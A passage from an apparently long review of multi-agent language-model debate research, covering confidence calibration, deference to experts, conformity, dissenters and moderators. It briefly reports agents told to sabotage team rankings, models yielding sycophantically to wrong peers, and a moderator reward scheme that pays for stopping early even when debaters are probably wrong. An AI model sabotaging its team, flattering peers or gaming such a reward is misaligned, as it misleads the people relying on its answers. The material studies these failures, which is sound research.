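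Lin and Hooi also report a "win rate", the share of cases in which the right agent has the higher confidence score, counting only cases where one agent is right and the scores differ. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama on exam questions, the first-round win rate was 47.5% with raw stated confidence, slightly worse than chance, and 69.4% after calibration with Platt scaling. Platt scaling normally preserves the order of a model's own confidence scores, so the improvement must have come from putting the two models on a common scale.

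So the scores may have mainly indicated to the agents which model was better. Working alone, Llama answered about 114 more of the 2,000 exam questions correctly than GPT-4o-mini. If the same lead held among the 359 disagreements used to calculate the win rate, someone who always sided with Llama would have been right about 66% of the time. The calibrated scores did only slightly better. A panel of identical copies has no stronger member to identify, so it might gain less from seeing the scores.

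The benefit did not carry over to another set of models. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, re-created the method with pairs of small open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, in one-round debates. They compared each method with the better agent working alone, using an accuracy score called weighted F1:

| Change in points | Ordinary debate | Debate with stated confidence | Elahi and colleagues' method |
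|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no reading questions | −4.8 | −5.3 | +0.5 |
| Stance of a text, first set | −6.0 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
| Stance of a text, second set | −8.2 | −7.3 | −0.9 |
| Hate speech | −3.3 | −2.8 | +3.4 |
| College exam questions | +4.4 | +4.4 | +3.4 |

Showing confidence made almost no difference in the study by Elahi and colleagues. They scored whichever agent had done better on separate questions, so the ordinary debate no longer had to settle disagreements at random. That may partly explain why the earlier advantage disappeared, though the smaller models, different tasks and single round could also explain it.

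### Using confidence after the debate

In the last column, the agents never see one another's confidence, and the software uses the calibrated scores only after they have finished. It replaces an agent's first answer with its second only if the agent's confidence has risen by more than a set threshold. If the two resulting answers agree, the software adds their log-odds to get a confidence for the pair. If they differ, it takes the more confident answer and subtracts the other's log-odds from its own.

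Two agents that agree with 80% confidence each would therefore get a combined confidence of 94%. That is too high if they partly share their evidence, as agents that have read each other's reasoning usually do. Elahi and colleagues multiply the combined log-odds by a discount fitted on separate questions. The best discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, and the median of 0.65 would reduce the 94% to 86%.

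The discount makes the final confidence more accurate but never changes which answer wins. Extending the log-odds rule to the three agents in the worked example gives the wrong answer a probability of 89%, and the discount lowers this to 80%. The panel could reach the right answer only by correcting the first agent's own claim of 95%.

This method avoided the large losses in the table, although the ordinary debate did better on exam questions. Its clearer advantage was in its final confidence scores, which separated right answers from wrong ones better than those of a single agent or an ordinary debate. Both this method and Platt scaling need questions with known answers from the same kind of task. Another possibility is to train models to state calibrated confidence themselves.

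### Whether agents can recognise a good argument

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* tested the effect of letting agents see one another's uncalibrated confidence. In each puzzle, the agents had to work out which characters were knights, who always tell the truth, which were knaves, who always lie, and which were spies, who may do either. The models included GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and several versions of Gemini 2.5.

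Showing the scores raised the share of characters identified correctly by 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, after adjusting for other differences between the debates. That gain isn't statistically significant, but it doesn't contradict the gains of three to five points that Lin and Hooi found, because the margin of error runs from a loss of one point to a gain of more than five. The scores may also have been less useful because they were uncalibrated.

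Agents that began a round on the side of a correct majority ended it right more than 97% of the time. How often agents corrected a shared mistake depended much more on the model. When an agent shared the majority's wrong answer, Gemini-2.5-flash switched to the right one in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, but in one of the panels Gemini-2.5-flash-lite did so in only 3.6%.

The researchers attribute this to majority pressure, which weaker models seem less able to resist. But these agents had all made the mistake themselves, so the weaker ones may have found the puzzle too hard. A control in which each agent reconsiders its answer alone would show how many could have corrected the mistake without the debate.

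In the study, DeepSeek-R1 also rated how sound each argument was. Agents that acted on highly rated arguments, whether their own or a peer's, ended up right more than 90% of the time. For most models, agents that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. But a good argument from a strong model did not always help its teammates. In puzzles with eight characters, the teammates were right 80% of the time when GPT-5-mini supplied a highly rated argument and 93% when the weaker GPT-4.1-mini did.

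The researchers infer that weak models can't tell when an argument is good. The comparison gives this some support, but it is confounded because GPT-4.1-mini's teammates included Gemini-2.5-flash, a strong model that might have found the answer without help. If the inference is right, an agent's skill gives it influence only when its listeners can recognise that skill. Listeners that can't may go by confidence, length or rank instead.

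### When the best agent has too little influence

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied panels that knew which member was the expert. Each panel of four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one task, taken from research on human groups, they ranked 15 items by how useful each would be after a crash landing on the Moon. A team's error was the sum of the differences between each item's position in its ranking and in NASA's. A second task concerned survival at sea, and a third asked the agents to rank four candidates for student president.

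One of the four agents received the expert information. In some runs, the prompt identified this agent and included instructions for the others to start from its complete ranking and avoid averaging. In a separate control, all four agents received the expert information.

| Ranking error | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
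| Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Four experts did about as well as one, so the discussion itself wasn't causing the errors. On the two survival tasks, telling teams who the expert was made almost no difference, so their main difficulty was using the expert's knowledge rather than identifying the expert. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human groups usually performed as well as their expert once they knew who it was.

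In the transcripts, the other agents proposed positions between the expert's and their own. On the Moon and student president tasks, teams that compromised more fell further behind the expert, while those that deferred more came closer. Some of this effect comes from the scoring, since a ranking halfway between a good one and a bad one will usually have a larger error than the good one. Larger teams also did worse relative to the expert.

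The same habit of averaging can also protect a team, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an item belongs in position 3. If the expert puts it there and three others put it in position 9, averaging gives 7.5, which is 4.5 places off, while following the expert would give the right position. If three agents correctly say 3 and a saboteur says 15, averaging gives 6, which is three places off, but following the saboteur would be 12 places off.

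Pappu and colleagues tested this by giving one agent the worst possible ranking and telling it to sabotage the team. The team's performance barely fell on either survival task. They suspect that compromise diluted the saboteur's influence as it had diluted the expert's, but they didn't test that explanation separately. Making agents more willing to defer could therefore help a panel that has a real expert, but leave it more vulnerable when its most forceful member is wrong.

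The ranking tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, and rankings make it unusually easy to compromise. Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams on 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks, with newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on some teams:

| | Best single member | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
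| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The largest loss relative to the expert, 41.1%, comes from runs in which nobody named the expert, although the abstract says that losses of up to this size occurred even when the team knew who the expert was. The figure compares the team with the last column. When Pappu and colleagues named the expert, the team beat its best single member on four of the five benchmarks, though some of the differences are small for 100 questions.

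This is less impressive than it sounds, because the named expert changed from question to question. Whenever any member had the right answer, the named expert was an agent that had it, and an ordinary user couldn't know which agent that was. Teams could have reached the figures in the last column by following the named expert every time, so they still failed to use some of the right answers they had.

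The panel would have done best on these tasks by following the expert completely, which would also have given it an influence asymmetry of 1, the highest possible score. A rule that spread influence evenly would have lowered the asymmetry score but given the expert's knowledge less weight. A high score is therefore a sign of failure only if the influential agent is no more reliable than the agents it sways.

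### Separating deserved from undeserved influence

To tell whether an agent deserves its influence, researchers need to know how often it was right when others followed it. They can measure this on questions with known answers, using only the cases in which an agent and a peer start out disagreeing and one of them is right. Suppose there are 100 such cases:

| Agent is right in | Peer switches when the agent is right | Peer switches when the agent is wrong | Helpful flips | Harmful flips |
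|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cases | 50% | 50% | 40 | 10 |
| 40 cases | 50% | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| 40 cases | 75% | 10% | 30 | 6 |

The agent causes 50 flips in each of the first two rows, but its influence helps in the first and does harm in the second. A measure that only counts flips would not show this difference. The peer doesn't judge the arguments in either row, and it benefits in the first only because the agent is usually right. In the last row, the agent is wrong more often than the peer, but its influence is still useful because the peer can tell when to follow it.

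Lin and Hooi report a win rate that shows whether the more confident agent tends to be right, but not whether the other agent follows it. Pitre and colleagues count who moved towards whom, without measuring whether the move was an improvement. A full measurement would count helpful and harmful flips separately and subtract those that the peer also makes in a reflection control.

Even that wouldn't show what the peer was responding to. An experimenter could test this by showing it the same argument with a high confidence score in some runs and a low one in others. If the peer switches more often when the score is high, whether or not the argument is right, it is following the score, and the panel's reliability will depend on how well such scores track correctness.

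## The case for bringing in an outside viewpoint

Following the most reliable member doesn't help a panel when no member has the right answer. On more than half of the expert questions that Pappu and colleagues gave their mixed teams, no team member was right. In Hao and colleagues' debates, about half of the GPT-4o agents that held steadily to a wrong answer had no peer with the right one.

Copies of one model often go wrong together because they learned the same mistake. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, NeurIPS 2024) gives the example of a question about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads". The models all connected the song with West Virginia but confused West Virginia with Virginia and gave the wrong answer. They could debate the question for ten rounds without correcting the mistake.

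An outside viewpoint might supply the right answer when the panel lacks it, or support an agent that has it but is about to give it up. Most of the experimental evidence concerns the second kind of help, which is easier to provide.

### Why copies settle on one answer

In Estornell and Liu's mathematical model, an agent first infers an idea behind the question, such as which gems to double in the treasure-chest problem, and then writes a response that expresses it. They call such an idea a latent concept. If $\theta$ is a concept, $x$ the question and $z_j$ the latest response of agent $j$, the weight that an agent gives to the concept is proportional to

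$P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\,\prod_j P(z_j \mid \theta)$

The first two factors describe what the agent would think alone, and the product adds the pull of the messages it reads.

Suppose an agent working alone thinks "double the rubies" is four times as likely to be the right reading as "double the diamonds", and each message is twice as likely under the reading it supports. Two messages saying 665, the answer under the diamonds reading, make the odds even. With five messages saying 665 and one saying 595, the odds on the right reading are 4 × 2 / 2⁵, or 1 to 4. Each additional 665 halves those odds, so enough similar messages will outweigh both the agent's own reading of the question and any dissent.

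Estornell and Liu prove that the chance that another round of debate changes the agents' favoured concept falls towards zero as the number of identical agents grows. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception.

These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that an agent's response depends only on the concept it has in mind, so a peer's reasoning can help only by pointing to a different concept. The multiplication also treats each message as independent evidence, even when the messages come from copies of one model that would make the same mistake. The proof about unchanging debates concerns very large panels, so it doesn't show how quickly three or six agents get stuck.

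The experiments give the theory some support. Estornell and Liu scripted 11 responses and varied how many gave a chosen answer. Models repeated that answer more often when more of the responses contained it. Debate also helped less when the agents' first responses were more alike in meaning. Arithmetic was an exception, probably because the software that compared meanings couldn't distinguish one calculation from another.

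### Selecting and correcting the messages

Estornell and Liu's remedy changes what the agents read between rounds:

1. **Quality pruning** keeps the half of all responses so far that are closest in meaning to the question.
2. **Diversity pruning** chooses the responses that differ most from one another among those that remain.
3. **Misconception refutation** asks a model to list the errors in each chosen response and to correct them with as few changes as possible.

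They tested panels of six copies over ten rounds, using GPT-3.5 and small open models from 2024 or earlier:

| Accuracy | One agent | Ordinary debate | All three steps | Refutation only | Diversity pruning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exams | 73% | 74% | 79% | 75% | 72% |
| Llama-3-8B, exams | 67% | 70% | 75% | 71% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B, exams | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 53% | 88% | 93% | 92% | 85% |
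| Llama-3-8B, arithmetic | 25% | 33% | 48% | 49% | 32% |

On arithmetic, refutation alone did as well as the full method. On exam questions, GPT-3.5 and Llama gained another four points when Estornell and Liu combined refutation with the two kinds of pruning. Diversity pruning alone did worse than ordinary debate in every comparison, although one of the differences is too small to matter. It also left Mistral eight points below a single agent.

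The theory can explain that failure. Estornell and Liu proved that diversity pruning helps when at least half of the agents share a misconception. But if five of six agents are right, picking the most varied messages keeps the one wrong message and discards some of the right ones.

Refutation is the step closest to an outside viewpoint, since a corrected message may contain a point that no debater had made. But the debaters' own models make the corrections, and a model that confuses West Virginia with Virginia may approve a response with the same error. Refutation also adds checks to each answer. Estornell and Liu compared it with a single agent and with ordinary debate, but a reflection control with the same number of checks would show how much of the gain requires debate.

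### Drawing different approaches from one model

Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, describe the same problem with a simpler equation. Let $p^{(t)}$ be the probability that an agent proposes a particular move in a game after $t$ rounds of debate between two agents. Then

$p^{(t+1)} = (p^{(t)})^2 + 2p^{(t)}(1-p^{(t)})\,p^{(0)}$

The first term is the chance that both agents already favour the move. The rest is the chance that only one agent favours it, multiplied by the chance that this agent wins the argument. The equation sets the chance of winning equal to the move's popularity before the debate, so the quality of the argument has no effect. A move that starts at 60% rises to 65%, 69% and then 74% over three rounds, while one that starts at 40% falls to 35%, 31% and 26%.

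Oh and colleagues tested the equation on Fibonacci Nim, a stone-taking game in which the best move can be calculated. Moves that a model chose more than half the time before debate became more common after three rounds, whether they were good or bad. The equation's average error was −2.5%, but positive and negative errors cancel out in that average. The equation's probabilities add up to 100% only when there are two possible moves. Comparing moves before and after debate also doesn't show whether the agents would have become just as set in their views by reconsidering alone.

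The DReaMAD method is meant to change the starting probabilities. The model first restates the problem and writes general strategies for it. It then writes a different prompt for each agent, so that copies of the same model approach the problem in different ways before they debate.

Much of the benefit came from writing down strategies before any discussion. Across four games, this raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of choosing the best move from 40% to 57%. GPT-4o improved from 41% to 47%, but it did just as well when only asked to reason step by step, and Qwen3-4B didn't improve. In complete games against GPT-4o, Oh and colleagues report a win rate 19% higher for DReaMAD than for ordinary debate. Giving the two agents different prompts also worked better than giving both the same improved prompt, so variety seems to have helped.

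The advantage mostly disappeared on common-sense questions, where GPT-4o scored 83.9% with DReaMAD and 84.3% with ordinary debate, and GPT-4o-mini scored 78.9% and 77.4%. DReaMAD also helped little in Chomp, a game with no known general winning strategy. DReaMAD can help a model use knowledge it already has, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

Varied starting answers make it more likely that at least one agent is right, but the agents still have to adopt the right answer. If each of three agents is right 30% of the time, at least one will be right 66% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 30% of the time when they always fail together. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to recommend varied starting answers, and reports that its methods beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six benchmarks. Its theory also implies that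 variety at the start doesn't make later rounds drift towards the right answer unless the agents also share calibrated confidence and give more weight to more confident answers.

### One correct voice

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, studied how an additional voice affects a model that already answers correctly on its own. They used 400 humanities exam questions on which Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, gave the right answer a probability above 80% when alone. Three other small models then argued for the same wrong answer, and the prompt ended with a statement that all three agreed.

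Kumarappan and Mujoo define the model's yield as the share of questions on which it gives way. They estimated it from the model's internal state at layer 25 of 32, checking whether that state was closer to the typical state for the wrong answer or the right one. They also ended each prompt partway through a sentence giving the answer, so the model had no chance to reason first.

To find where the model yields to its peers, they ran each question with and without the peers' messages, then copied the internal state from the run without messages into the run with them, one layer at a time. Copying at layer 12 or earlier made no difference, because the messages could still affect later layers. Copying at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the probability that the right answer had lost. The change happens mainly between layers 14 and 18 and comes from the attention components, which carry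 information from one part of the text to another. In Mistral-7B, it happens in the same layers.

The "RLHF" in the title stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage that rewards responses people rate highly. Researchers often blame it for sycophancy. But base models, which haven't been through that stage, yielded at least as much as their instruction-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families. Zhu and colleagues' scripted tests gave similar results. In one condition, later training reduced the yield of Qwen2.5-7B from 92% to 38%. RLHF therefore can't be the main source of the problem in these models.

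Reducing the effect of peer pressure inside the model did little to restore the right answer. When Kumarappan and Mujoo subtracted the average difference between the model's internal states with and without that pressure, the probability of the peers' answer fell by 32.5 points, but only 10.5 of those points went to the right answer and the rest went to other wrong options.

A peer that gave the right answer worked much better. Kumarappan and Mujoo presented the peers' messages inside the user's message, as if they were the model's own earlier replies, or as output from a software tool.

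| Yield | Three wrong peers | Two wrong, one right | Three wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 75.8% | 5.3% | 12.8% |
| Model's own replies | 97.8% | 24.5% | 60.3% |
| Tool output | 97.8% | 44.3% | 76.8% |

The main reported reduction, 54 to 73 points, comes from replacing one of three wrong peers with a correct one. A facilitator would usually add a peer without removing anyone, so the last column is the better guide, even though those runs used a slightly different set of peers. Adding a correct peer still helps a great deal when the peers' messages appear in the user's message, but much less in the other two formats.

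With unnamed peers, adding an announcement that all three agreed raised the rate of yielding from 35.8% to 81.0%. That announcement would be false for a panel with a dissenter, so part of the dissenter's benefit may come from removing the announcement.

Kumarappan and Mujoo argue that a correct dissenter is more dependable than a defensive prompt. Their best prompt told the model to be sceptical of claims about what other models had said. It cut the yield from 76% to 11% in the situation it was written for, but only from 64% to 50% when the user's message stated the wrong answer without mentioning peers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they tested the dissenter in all three formats but the prompt only against different claims in the user's message. Nobody yet knows whether the prompt would also fail when the peers' messages looked like the model's own replies.

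The model responded mainly to which answer the dissenter named. A dissenter that briefly said it disagreed and then gave the right answer, without an argument, produced 80% to 90% of the full benefit. In two formats, deliberately poor arguments for the right answer did worse than no argument.

That limits how useful the result is to a facilitator. The dissenter was always right, and a facilitator who could always bring in a correct dissenter wouldn't need the panel. The dissenter also gave an answer that the model already believed, so it served as a reminder. The experiment doesn't show that an outsider can lead a panel to an answer that none of its members had.

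The percentages also depend on how Kumarappan and Mujoo measured yield. With four wrong peers in the user's message, yield was 80% when the prompt ended with the unfinished sentence and 68% when it didn't. The 68% estimate dropped to 49% when they calibrated that measurement on more questions. The large differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the exact figures.

### Who can supply the dissent

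A facilitator who doesn't know the answer can still decide where a different opinion should come from. The easiest choice is a devil's advocate, an agent assigned to argue against whatever the panel favours. It needs no special knowledge, but it would object to a right answer as readily as to a wrong one, so its objection is no evidence that the panel has made a mistake. The objection helps only if it leads the others to notice something they had missed. When Qian secretly told one agent to oppose its partner, the partner switched answers only slightly more often than in ordinary debates.

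A sincere dissenter has reached a different answer without being told to, so its disagreement is some evidence that the panel may be wrong. This holds only if the dissenter is reasonably accurate and doesn't share the panel's errors. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that sincere dissent makes human groups think more widely than role-played dissent does. People who play devil's advocate often have no real disagreement to express, and they can't speak for members who keep a different view to themselves.

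Software can take over the role, which spares people the social consequences of disagreeing. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 people in groups of four. Three "seniors" in each group could influence the pay of one "junior", and the instructions gave the junior different priorities from the seniors'. After every eight messages, GPT-4o generated a challenge to the prevailing view. Participants' satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, but their sense that they could safely disagree didn't change significantly.

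In a larger experiment with 96 people, the same researchers tested whether an AI could also voice the junior's objections (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*). In half of the groups, the junior could privately send an objection to the AI, which reworded it and posted it as its own. The AI also posted objections it had generated itself, so the seniors couldn't tell which ones came from the junior.

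Juniors participated more when they had this private channel, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. Without the channel, counterarguments that the AI came up with itself improved the atmosphere and satisfaction. About 80% of final decisions still matched the seniors' preference.

The tasks were choosing a team leader and choosing a contractor. Neither had a right answer, so neither experiment shows that dissent improved a decision. Much of the difficulty for the juniors was also social, whereas language models in a debate have no bonus at stake. Nemeth's distinction between sincere and assigned dissent may matter for models mainly because only the sincere dissenter's answer carries information.

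A different model can offer sincere dissent because it may not share the panel's misconceptions. In Estornell and Liu's experiments, however, mixed panels did no better than panels of GPT-3.5 alone. Three GPT-3.5 agents and three Llama-3 agents got 73% of exam questions right in ordinary debate, compared with 74% for six copies of GPT-3.5 and 70% for six of Llama-3. On arithmetic, the mixed panel scored 76% and the GPT-3.5 panel 88%. The models were uneven in ability, which made the added ones poor sources of advice. A better test would add a model as strong as the panel but with different weaknesses. Even then, models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same errors.

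Of the things an outsider can contribute, new evidence depends least on who provides it. If an agent uses a calculator to double 140 rubies and gets 280, the result corrects the treasure-chest panel's error whether or not anyone trusts that agent. Evidence can also help when every available model has the same misconception, as long as the source is independent of their training. Giving agents different information before they start helps for the same reason. Neither Estornell and Liu nor Kumarappan and Mujoo tested outside evidence, so the claim that it works better than another opinion still rests on reasoning from first principles.

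### The cost of a wrong outsider

Suppose a facilitator challenges every panel, whatever its answer. Let $q$ be the share of panels that are right beforehand, $r$ the chance that the challenger names the right answer when the panel is wrong, $a$ the chance that the panel then adopts it, and $b$ the chance that the challenge talks a correct panel out of its answer. The change in accuracy is

$(1-q)\,r\,a - q\,b$

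Here is the result with invented but plausible values of $r$ = 50%, $a$ = 40% and $b$ = 5%:

| Panels right beforehand | Gained | Lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 points | 3 points | +5 points |
| 80% | 4 points | 4 points | 0 |
| 90% | 2 points | 4.5 points | −2.5 points |

A challenger that misleads only one correct panel in twenty helps on hard questions but does harm on easy ones. A facilitator can estimate $q$ from the panel's record on similar questions, but $b$ is harder to estimate because it depends on who speaks and how.

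Kumarappan and Mujoo found that how often a model yields to a wrong answer can vary widely. When one wrong voice appeared among three correct ones, in messages that looked like the model's own replies, the model yielded only 0.25% of the time. When the user's message mentioned no peers and flatly stated that the wrong answer was correct, it yielded 64% of the time. The model had known the answer to all of these questions, so it would presumably be easier to mislead on questions it found difficult.

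How often a model yields also depends on the type of question. When a single user insisted on a wrong answer, the model yielded on 34% of biology questions and 65.5% of questions that required calculation. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that a model can more easily check a false claim against a fact it remembers than against an answer it has to work out. If so, outsiders are most likely to mislead a model on the problems where people hope debate will help.

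These findings favour an outsider who doesn't announce an answer. In both experiments on human discussions, the researchers had the AI ask questions, because earlier work suggested that questions prompt more reflection than direct counterarguments. With a panel of models, the outsider could ask "Which gems does the problem say to double?" instead of saying "The answer is 595." A question can still make a correct panel recheck its work, and language models sometimes change right answers when they reconsider, but it doesn't give them a particular wrong answer to adopt.

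### When to bring it in

Experiments have introduced new views at quite different moments:

| | Who supplied the new view | When | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estornell and Liu | The debaters' own models, by correcting messages | Before every new round | Ordinary debate |
| Oh and colleagues | The model, by writing varied prompts | Before the first answers | Ordinary debate |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | The researchers, who knew the answer | In the single prompt before the answer | Only wrong peers |
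| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o, in human groups | Every eight messages | The same group without AI |

Only Estornell and Liu changed a debate between language models while it was under way, and their corrections came from within the panel. The benefit usually appeared in later rounds. Diversity pruning made agents less likely to repeat the majority's answer, but they didn't measure whether one agent dominated. An outsider could increase dominance if the other agents all started following it.

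The entrenchment equation is a reason to act early. Suppose the right move starts at 40% and an outsider raises it to 60% mid-debate. The agents still settle later disagreements by their original preference, so the move falls back to 55%, 50% and 45% over the next three rounds. If better preparation had made it 60% from the start, it would have risen to 74%. No one has tested the equation on a mid-debate intervention, and an argument good enough to change the agents' minds might also change how they settle later disagreements.

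If every agent hears the same outside view before giving its first answer, the answers are no longer independent and cannot provide a majority-vote baseline. The facilitator can avoid this by collecting the first answers privately, then bringing in the outsider before the agents read one another's answers. This also lets the facilitator see any initial disagreement, which in Shu's panels had nearly vanished after one round.

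The facilitator could then bring in the outsider only when a panel disagrees. That would spare many correct panels an unnecessary challenge, but it would miss shared misconceptions, which produce agreement from the start. In Shu's experiment, the judges were already unanimous on 8 of the 24 pieces of code that the majority misjudged. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* found that some weaker models almost never corrected a wrong answer they shared with the majority, so panels that agree on a wrong answer are also the least likely to recover without help. To catch these errors, a facilitator would have to challenge some unanimous panels too, perhaps a random sample or those working on topics where the model has often been wrong.

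## The case for moderators and rules on who hears whom

A facilitator can also change how arguments reach the agents without changing the arguments themselves. It can decide when the debate stops, which messages each agent reads, whether agents know who wrote them, and how to prompt agents to treat disagreement. These changes are easier to arrange than a correct dissenter because the facilitator doesn't need to know the right answer. They won't help much when no agent has the right answer, unless one finds it while rechecking.

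Such a rule reduces harmful conformity if it prevents more harmful flips than helpful ones. Faster or wider agreement is weak evidence of this.

### A moderator that asks for common ground

Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, compared a neutral moderator with a "consensus builder" that prompted debaters to look for common ground. The debaters were two copies of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model. They debated 100 topics from Change My View, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. Reza told both debaters to be contrarian and persuasive, and gave them five rounds.

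Software converted each debater's final position into a vector representing its meaning, then measured how similar the two vectors were, with 1 as the maximum. Under the neutral moderator, many debates scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Under the consensus builder, scores that low were rarer, and the most common scores were between 0.8 and 0.95. Reza charts this shift but gives no average for either moderator.

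The debaters' confidence in their own arguments was about 0.78 under both moderators. Reza concludes that the moderator changed the conversation without changing how the debaters reason. But the debaters reported these scores themselves, and the scores would look the same if they had simply complied with a request to agree.

The similarity score is also a loose measure of agreement, since two statements about the same topic can resemble each other even when they disagree. Reza's example of a debate that broke down, about whether film critics judge films by ideology, still ended with a score of 0.770, compared with an average of 0.880 across 362 debates between two Llama-3.2-3B agents with a neutral moderator.

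The consensus builder produced more agreement, as intended, but the topics have no right answers against which to judge that agreement. I expect this kind of moderator would be risky on factual questions.

 There is no sensible midpoint between 595 and 665, and Pappu and colleagues' teams did worse than their expert partly because they compromised.

### A facilitator that watches participation

In *The Virtual Roundtable*, Dorn, Khan and Mumford (2026) describe a facilitator they built at Meta for brainstorming sessions among agents with different personas. The facilitator stays silent by default, but after every comment it sees each agent's comment count and share of the total. If one agent is dominating or the group is converging too early, it can choose the next speaker or send guidance to particular agents. The guidance stays in an agent's prompt until the agent reports that it has responded.

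Other rules spread participation. When the facilitator doesn't choose a speaker, an especially eager agent can interrupt. Otherwise the software picks the speaker by weighing eagerness, past participation and chance. In the main example, 13 agents discussed uses for AI smart glasses, and each could submit two ideas and cast five votes. Voting opened only after all the ideas had been submitted, so early votes couldn't discourage later ideas.

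Dorn and colleagues ran 34 sessions with between 0 and 25 minutes of discussion before the agents submitted ideas. As discussion time increased, the longest chain of earlier contributions behind each idea grew from 10.8 steps to 70.7 on average. The ideas became no more varied (variety had a correlation of 0.16 with discussion time, which chance could explain). Longer discussions also give agents more messages to cite, which would be expected to lengthen the chains on its own.

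Every session had the facilitator, so the experiment can't show what the facilitator contributed. Conformity is also hard to recognise in a transcript. In one example, the "Tech Enthusiast" proposed processing some data in the cloud to save battery life, then switched to processing everything on the glasses after three other agents objected on grounds of privacy and reliability. Dorn and colleagues present this as debate improving an idea, but one agent giving way to three would look much the same. The explanation for the switch comes from the agent's own summary, which is weak evidence of why it switched.

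Participation figures would also be of little use in a standard debate, where every agent speaks once per round and so has an equal share of the comments even if one agent persuades all the others. A facilitator might spot an unusually long message, like those in Ko and colleagues' experiment, by counting words, but would have to track who moves towards whose answer to detect dominance.

### Learning when to stop

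In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to moderate and left the debaters unchanged. After each round, the moderator reads the question and the latest responses, then either continues the debate or stops it and gives a final answer. Most experiments used two debaters and allowed up to five rounds.

The training data came from debates on 500 grade-school maths problems and 500 exam questions. For each decision, the moderator could earn three points:

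- one for using the required format;
- one for stopping when at least one debater had the right answer, or for continuing when none did;
- one for giving the right answer when it stopped.

This scheme favours stopping early. Let $a$ be the chance that at least one debater is right, and $c$ the chance that the moderator gives the right answer if it stops. Leaving aside the format point, stopping earns $a + c$ on average and continuing earns $1 - a$, so the moderator should stop whenever

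$2a + c > 1$

If the moderator always recognises a right answer but never finds one itself, then $c = a$ and it should stop as soon as $a$ exceeds one third. Stopping can therefore bring a higher reward even when the debaters are probably all wrong.

| Accuracy | One agent reasoning step by step | Debate, then vote | Debate, trained moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B debaters** | | | |
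| Grade-school maths | 83.4% | 79.0% | 83.8% |
| Competition maths | 33.6% | 27.8% | 35.8% |
| Exam questions | 62.6% | 61.8% | 67.2% |
| **Qwen-2.5-14B debaters** | | | |
| Grade-school maths | 92.4% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Competition maths | 44.0% | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| Exam questions | 64.2% | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| **Qwen-3-30B debaters** | | | |
| Grade-school maths | 93.8% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| Competition maths | 37.8% | 30.4% | 59.6% |
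| Exam questions | 76.8% | 75.2% | 79.8% |

A vote between two debaters is easy to beat because it can't settle a disagreement. But the trained moderator also did better than a vote among three Llama debaters, scoring 66.0% against 62.8% on exam questions.

Part of the moderator's 29-point gain for Qwen-3-30B on competition maths may come from presenting answers in a form that the scoring software accepts. The vote with Qwen-3-30B scored 30.4%, but *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.0% on questions from the same set for a vote among three copies of Qwen3-8B, a smaller model of the same generation. This gap suggests that unfinished or badly formatted answers lowered the larger model's score.

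Training most clearly improved the moderator's use of right answers that debaters had proposed. On the 500 exam questions in the Llama test, debaters proposed a right answer in 385 debates under an untrained moderator, which still gave a wrong final answer in 77 of them. Under the trained moderator, they proposed a right answer in 351 debates, probably because it ended debates sooner, but it gave a wrong final answer in 15 of them.

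In one example, both debaters began with the right answer, "friendship". The untrained moderator let them continue until one debater's own argument led it to switch to "luxury", which the moderator then chose. The trained moderator ended the debate while both were still right. Stopping early prevents switches to a wrong answer, but it doesn't make the debaters less likely to give way. It also prevents any corrections that another round would have produced.

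Debates that stopped early used fewer tokens than other debates, but more than a single agent. On grade-school maths, the moderated Llama debates used about 3,500 tokens per question and scored 83.8%, while one agent reasoning step by step used about 340 and scored 83.4%.

### Choosing which peers each agent reads

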